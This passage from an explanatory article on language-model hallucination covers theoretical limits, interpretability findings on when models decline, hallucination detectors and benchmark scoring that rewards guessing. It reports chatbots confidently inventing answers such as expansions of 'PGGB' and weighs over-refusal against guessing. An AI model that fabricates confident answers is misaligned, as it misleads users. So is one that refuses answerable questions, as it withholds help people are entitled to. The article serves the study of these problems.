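
The once-seen bound concerns facts a model never had a chance to learn. But in the scientist test by Hu and colleagues, many errors had another cause. Across the eight model configurations, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model answered both deciding questions correctly when asked them separately. No configuration got both questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. Missing knowledge still made errors much more likely. GPT-5.2 on its high thinking setting chose the wrong scientist in 6% of cases when it knew both facts, and in 37% when it didn't.

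More reasoning should help when a model fails to use a fact it knows, and it often did. The error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 23.9% to 6.2% on a higher thinking setting, and DeepSeek's fell from 37.2% to 10.6% with its reasoning mode. But GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Reasoning would not reveal a stranger's birthday, so the errors that the once-seen bound describes need a different remedy.

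The two accounts are compatible. Kalai and colleagues would call a model that can state a fact but not apply it a poor model for the task. Hu and colleagues tested finished assistants on a forced choice and explicitly excluded cases where a model makes up facts it doesn't know. It is still unknown what share of everyday hallucinations each cause accounts for.

### Pretrained models and finished assistants

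The theorem covers calibrated pretrained models, but the chatbots people use have also been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned assistant to be, too. Whether a real assistant abstains appropriately depends on its internal workings and on how developers score its answers, neither of which is determined by pretraining theory.

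The bound also has little bearing on faithfulness. Someone can check a summary against its source document and discard it if it contains anything unsupported, but can't check a birthday against training text that omits it. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why models must produce unfaithful summaries.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their bound that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that it is, but by a different kind of argument. They count any program that answers every question as a language model, and any answer that differs from a "ground truth" function, which gives the one correct answer to each question, as a hallucination. They then construct a ground truth that makes every model on a list wrong.

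Suppose the list begins with three models, which answer three yes-or-no questions like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The ground truth is the opposite of each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions. If answers aren't limited to yes or no, the ground truth can also differ from several models at once. Xu and colleagues use this to construct a ground truth for which every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

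The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It shows that for any given model, there is some possible set of truths that the model would get wrong. It doesn't show that this set describes the actual world, or that anyone would ask the questions the model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues do identify some real tasks that models can't do, such as listing all strings of a given length made from two letters. There are more than a quadrillion such strings of length 50, so no model could finish the list, but failing to finish a list is different from inventing a restaurant that doesn't exist. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to external knowledge.

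Later papers repeat the claim with further assumptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same diagonal argument to call hallucination inevitable for any learning system that works in open-ended domains. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and counts a refusal as a failure. No person could meet the equivalent request either, and refusing seems the right response.

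Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. Infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a million characters, but if only one prompt in a billion is that long, a model could be wrong about all of them and still make only one error in a billion answers. They prove that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

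Their reply succeeds against the diagonal argument, but "enough" data may be a great deal. They assume the truth has no pattern, so a model can be sure only of answers it has seen, and the training data would have to cover nearly every question people ask. In other words, Turing's estimate of the missing share would have to approach zero, which is hard to achieve for facts such as people's birthdays and lunches.

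Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer if it may abstain but must never give a wrong answer. His example is a formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, such as standard arithmetic. The theory proves some statements, disproves others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may give any answer for the undecided ones. Such a program would computably separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which logicians proved impossible long ago.

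A program can still avoid every error here by abstaining, but some of the questions it declines will have definite answers. Imamura stresses that this is a worst case and doesn't show how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't arise in simpler domains. For example, the list of restaurants in Boston is finite, so computability theory doesn't rule out a program that answers correctly about every restaurant on the list and says "I don't know" about any other name.

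## What happens inside a model when it should say "I don't know"

A language model has no list of the names it knows about, so it can say "I don't know" at the right times only if its internal activity differs between names it has learned facts about and names it hasn't. Researchers have found such differences in several models, but the models often answer questions about unfamiliar names anyway.

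### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The researchers broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as a famous athlete. Researchers test whether a feature causes a behaviour or only accompanies it by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes.

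In Claude, the features that lead to "I can't answer that" are active by default. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names become active and suppress the default, so the model answers. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default stays on and the model declines. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

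This can also go wrong without any intervention, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly switched off the default, and the model produced a plausible title. Weakening the familiar-name features enough made it decline to answer. This may help explain why models invent references so readily, since a well-known author's name is more familiar than most of their paper titles.

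Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. The evidence therefore comes from a handful of cases. In one test, activating the features for unfamiliar names failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on many more names. They asked Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

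They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large catalogue. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers that one can add to the state:

new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

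Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all questions about unknown names, instead of only some. The same change could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction could make it invent an answer. The model normally declined when asked about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with this direction added, it gave his date of birth as 1 August 1994.

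But pushing the model along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, so the Wilson Brown example makes the effect look more reliable than it is. The pushes were also about twice the size of the internal state. Effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The two directions also affect how the model looks up facts. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them fetch facts associated with a name. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

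Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the pretrained model, but the same directions also steered the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the familiarity signal, and post-training seems to connect it to declining to answer.

### The dispute over hallucination neurons

A neuron is a single unit of the network, and a model has hundreds of thousands or millions of them. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is a hallucination. The study tested six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

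They collected right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept only about nine of some 459,000 neurons. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

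The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, they were 72% to 97% accurate for five of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on these questions was 43%, lower than with random neurons, which weakens the claim that the signal holds across settings.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi trained such classifiers separately on six domains, including law, finance and computer code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The average was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the domain they were trained on, but only 0.563 when they were tested on a different one.

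They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their domains also differ in the task. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw, so a "hallucination" in these domains is a wrong label. The neurons may therefore differ as much because of the task as because of the subject.

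Two later papers support this reading. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found poor transfer between types of question even within medicine. For one model, a detector trained on questions about research abstracts scored 0.868 on other questions of that type and 0.494 on medical licensing questions. By contrast, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used only open factual questions in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Their detector for Gemma 3 4B, trained on general trivia, scored 0.811 on trivia and 0.868 on biomedical questions.

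In their September 2026 study, Cavus and colleagues also examined whether the selected neurons are special. Of the 22, 19 had at least one close substitute, meaning another neuron whose activity rose and fell with theirs. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty makes the classifier keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Retraining on resampled data only partly reproduced the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

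Vankadaru and colleagues found the same redundancy in four models. Carefully selected neurons beat random ones mainly in groups of fewer than about 50. The difference disappeared by about 300 neurons, and 500 random neurons from the right layer detected errors nearly as well as the best selection. Comparing a small set of selected neurons with an equally small random set, as *H-Neurons* does, can therefore make the selected neurons look more exceptional than they are.

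The papers disagree most about whether these neurons cause hallucinations:

| Study | Models | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4–70 billion parameters | Scaled the neurons' activity by 0 to 3 | Higher activity generally made models more compliant |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3–8 billion | Switched the neurons off or amplified them | No significant change in hallucination rates |
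| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four, 7–8 billion | Steered selected neurons or the overall pattern | No significant advantage over controls in 16 comparisons |
| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4 billion | Switched the neurons off | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points |

"Compliant" here means that the models more often accepted false premises, gave in to unjustified criticism or followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues see hallucination as one form of over-compliance, but they didn't show that changing the neurons reduces ordinary factual errors. Small samples may partly explain the null results, since some of the medical comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinations.

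Cavus and colleagues say their results "refine rather than refute" the original claim, because the effects were statistically significant. But switching the neurons off made the models less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons produced false answers. Perhaps the neurons help models answer difficult questions, which are also the ones models tend to get wrong.

In all these studies, a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is likely to be wrong, and a simple classifier can read it. None of them shows that a unique set of neurons produces false answers, or that switching such a set off makes a model reliably more truthful. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), another September paper, also detects hallucinations from selected neurons and explicitly makes no causal claim.

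### Committing early and abstaining late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision to answer in larger components, namely attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary fact.

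Before a model writes its first token, it has a score, or logit, for every possible token. The researchers compared the best token for starting an answer with the best token for starting an admission of ignorance:

margin = highest logit for answering − highest logit for abstaining

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases. In one example, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one.

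The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to widen the gap between the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. The components whose gates resisted made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that pushed the model to answer were mostly in earlier layers, while many of those that pushed it to abstain were in the last fifth of the network, often too late or too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

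Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold cut wrongly answered questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary refusals from 32% to about 42%. When the researchers removed the components that favoured answering, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering rather than the reverse. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which these components promote answering and the abstaining components weakly oppose them. Nguyen and colleagues think the answering components also carry the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

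Claude starts out inclined to decline and familiarity suppresses this, whereas in these ten models the push towards answering builds up first. Both accounts may be right, because an unfamiliar name gives Claude an obvious reason to decline, while a question whose answer is missing from the text may contain only familiar names and look ordinary. Neither study tested both explanations on the same model.

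The circuit's activity can also help decide when a model should abstain. A small network that read this activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, up from 69.2% for the margin alone, and cut unnecessary refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network that read the same number of components outside the circuit reached only about 69%. But an existing detector called HaMI, which doesn't use the circuit, averaged about 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on knowing where the circuit is. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which include many everyday hallucinations.

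### Probes on internal activity

A classifier that reads a model's internal activity is called a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of internal activity values, w the list of weights and b a constant. Developers train the probe on answers they have marked as right or wrong. The probe can use the activity at the last token of the prompt to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything.

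With this kind of probe, Vankadaru and colleagues reached AUROC scores of 0.77 to 0.86 on medical questions. Even the best-scoring probe produces many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B got about 208 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of these errors, the probe flags about 166 wrong answers and 187 right ones. That may be acceptable if a flag sends the question to a doctor, but not if the system refuses to answer flagged questions.

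A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) therefore uses probes to look for individual invented names, dates and similar items while the model writes.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another way to detect uncertainty is to ask the same question several times. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The comparison should be by meaning rather than wording, because "1971" and "It opened in 1971" are the same answer.

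Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used for errors that come and go at random, deals with this by comparing meanings. The system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge. It then calculates

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. (Some versions weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them.)

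Suppose a user asks ten times when a restaurant opened. Five answers mean 1971, three mean 1974 and two mean 1968, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. For ten samples, entropy ranges from 0 (1 × ln 1) when all the answers are identical to about 2.30 nats when they all differ.

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers vary, so it can't detect a systematic error. If the restaurant opened in 1974 and the model answers 1971 every time, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered 1974 every time.

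Sampling settings also affect the score. If each answer were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square the shares in the example and rescale them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.85, although the model's knowledge would be unchanged. Preference training can sharpen the distribution in the same way, so it may make a model look more certain on this test without making it more accurate.

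### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores:

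| Detector | Errors that vary | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done better than chance in the last column, because the researchers selected errors where the model's answers didn't disagree. Probes also did worse on these repeated errors but stayed well above chance, so a model's internal activity can contain a sign of error even when its answers never vary.

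In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that vary were much rarer, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the mistakes. Tan and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning. A strong prior that favours a wrong answer would have this effect.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen always gave the same wrong answer. The improved probe has the second model read the first model's answer, then combines the signals from both models.

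### What detection costs

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. The model has to generate, say, ten answers to one question, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further judgements. A probe needs only one pass through the model, but somebody has to collect marked answers to train it. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), all the experiments together took four to eight hours on one consumer graphics card, and the methods that needed several answers per question used most of that time. A compromise is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to get a similar signal with less computation. Such a probe would presumably also miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

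The extra samples don't guarantee good detection either. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595, while the best run of a detector combining 31 signals reached 0.825. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.53 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but they tested whether it could identify unanswerable questions. It is poorly suited to that task because a model that says "I don't know" ten times also has an entropy of zero.

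Detector scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models, questions and sampling settings differ. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, from trivia to code and summaries. Detector performance depended on the task and the model. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best achievable performance but didn't help reliably, and collecting the evidence often took more resources than any other step. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers as right or wrong, so its mistakes affect the scores.

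Most people who use a commercial chatbot can't see its internal activity, so they can't use a probe. They can ask the same question again, which exposes some guesses but not errors the model repeats. Asking another company's model should expose more of those errors, but the user still needs a source to tell which of the two conflicting answers is right.

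## How scoring rewards guessing, and how often models hallucinate

A model may answer a question even when its internal activity indicates that the answer is probably wrong, because developers usually score an admission of ignorance as a failure. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer rather than an admission of ignorance.

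### Why guessing wins

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it made 36 false statements and the first made none.

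Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scale may still favour made-up answers. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Many tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

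Ranking models by accuracy can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

The incentive to guess is clear, but how much it affects the models people use is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, training methods and final models partly by test scores, so adding a hallucination test changes little while the main tests reward guessing. They don't measure how much scores influence these choices, though their experience at OpenAI should give them some idea of how a developer uses its scores.

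### How sure a model should be before it answers

The usual remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering is worthwhile when

p − L(1 − p) > 0

which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering gains an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, while at 70% it loses an average of 0.2 points. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

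A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, answering again raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the two scales rank models identically.

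No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Getting a restaurant's opening year wrong does a diner almost no harm, but a wrong answer about the sauce could badly harm a diner with a peanut allergy. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic has used a "net score" that sets the penalty at 1. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but not right for every use.

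### Stating the penalty in the question

Their proposal is the open rubric, a scoring rule stated in the question. For example, the question might end with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit, or that only right answers count and the model should make its best guess. The model can then decide whether to guess or abstain based on the rule, as students do when they know how an exam will be marked. Under a closed rubric, the model isn't told how the test scores errors.

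In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric on the SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. This is a version of the repeated sampling used in semantic entropy that takes less computation, and it also misses errors that a model repeats.

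The table shows the results under a closed rubric. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty:

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

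The check removed many errors from every model but also lowered each model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. For Gemini 3 Pro, it suppressed about ten right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth having whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

Next, the researchers stated the rule in each question. These are the average scores, where 1 would mean that every answer was right:

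| Model | No penalty, no check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, no check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now helped every model, and it also helped when the penalty was 3 or 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt such methods, while closed accuracy scores discourage them.

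Part of this result follows from the design. When the rule stated that there was no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so it is not surprising that accuracy stopped falling. A penalty of 1 also favours the original check when the question doesn't mention the penalty. Under the closed rubric, Gemini 3 Pro's score with that penalty rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Deducting points for errors is therefore enough to make the check raise scores instead of lowering them, whether or not the question mentions the deduction.

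Stating the rule does change how the models behave, though. Without any check, telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that only right answers counted raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its ordinary accuracy had understated how many questions it could answer correctly.

The models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough.

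One objection to stating the penalty in tests is that real users don't state one. A model could learn to follow stated rules in tests and still guess when unsure everywhere else. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which don't state the penalty, are more like real use, and that a closed test with suitable penalties could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. But somebody would have to decide how harmful each error is, which is difficult and often subjective. When the penalty is stated, everyone can agree on the right behaviour, and varying the penalty tests whether the model can adjust.

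That seems a good defence of open rubrics as a test of whether a model can control its guessing, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over to ordinary conversation. An operator, such as a hospital or a travel site, could partly close the gap by putting a threshold in its standing instructions to the model, since it has more information about the consequences of errors than the model has. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining leave out useful answers such as "I would guess 1974, but I'm not sure".

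### Training models to abstain

If developers train a model with rewards and only right answers earn one, training encourages guessing for the same reason that leaderboards do. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0, the best strategy is to answer only when the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L).

Training with a fixed penalty teaches the model a single confidence threshold. With L = 3, the model should learn to decline whenever it is less than 75% sure, even if the user would accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right. Stating a different penalty in each training question, as in an open rubric, should make the model better able to adjust its threshold.

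Another possibility is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. One suitable reward is

c − (c − q)²

If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)²

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its real chance of being right. It also scores higher by choosing the most likely answer, because p² rises with p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 90% scores 0.27. The user can then apply whatever confidence threshold suits the situation.

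Good calibration doesn't guarantee few hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong, and as badly calibrated as possible if they are all right. They also note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be safer for them.

Training that discourages guessing can also go too far. A model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless. Suppose a model would be right on 95% of routine questions but declines half of them. Per 100 questions, it avoids 2.5 errors but loses 47.5 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

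GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, and its caution on them was justified. Kalai and colleagues also tested it with a stated rule that only right answers counted. It then declined only 1.5%, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about six of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right, so almost anyone would be better off without the extra answers.

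This doesn't show that GPT-5-mini's abstentions are equally sensible on easier questions, where declining would lose more correct answers. The comparison with o4-mini also doesn't isolate the effect of training for abstention, because the two models differ in other ways. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that push models to abstain, the trade-off was less favourable: unnecessary refusals rose by about as many percentage points as wrongly answered questions fell. A test of abstention therefore needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

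### Present rates on hard questions

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its 3,000 questions cover business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them, according to the paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Models take the test without tools, so the scores don't show how they would do with web search.

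The test reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

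Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest effort setting, has both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. The remaining 9% or so are abstentions and partly right answers. The hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

The 57% describes only the 21 questions in 100 that the model doesn't get right. On those, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. This is a weakness, but it affects fewer questions than it would in a model that knew less. Counting only fully right and wrong answers, about 13% are wrong, so the model doesn't make up more than half of its answers. A model with 30% right answers and the same 12% wrong ones would have a hallucination rate of about 17% instead of 57%.

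The hallucination rate can even get worse when a model learns something. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to one in every hundred questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

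This could affect a model's overall ranking. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model ability and the hallucination rate for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the example, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14. The model would score slightly lower on the index even though it knew more and made no more mistakes. Its net score, by contrast, would rise by one point.

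Gemini 4 Carbon, on a medium effort setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes this as the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. At that accuracy or higher, wrong answers would make up at most about 2.3% of its responses, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But its net score is at most 64, the third-best result on the test, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%, and it must decline or only partly answer at least about a third of the questions.

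The better model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.2 scores higher because it gives more right answers. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is between 45% and 65%, it starts to score higher than Fable 5.2 at some penalty between about 1.3 and 3.5. A user who needs to be at least 80% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 4, should therefore prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, while one who accepts even odds should prefer Fable 5.2.

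A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards and presumably knows far less than the two models with lower rates. Kalai and colleagues likewise call it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. A small model can achieve a low rate by recognising the limits of its knowledge or simply by declining very often, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

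The first version of the test already showed that the models that know the most aren't always the ones that hold back when unsure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score. The most accurate models at the time, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored lower because they guessed so often. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

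There is little sign that memorising the published questions raised models' scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models are wrong in everyday use.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models sometimes get even easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), a Google DeepMind test, measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find simple. In one example, models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly.

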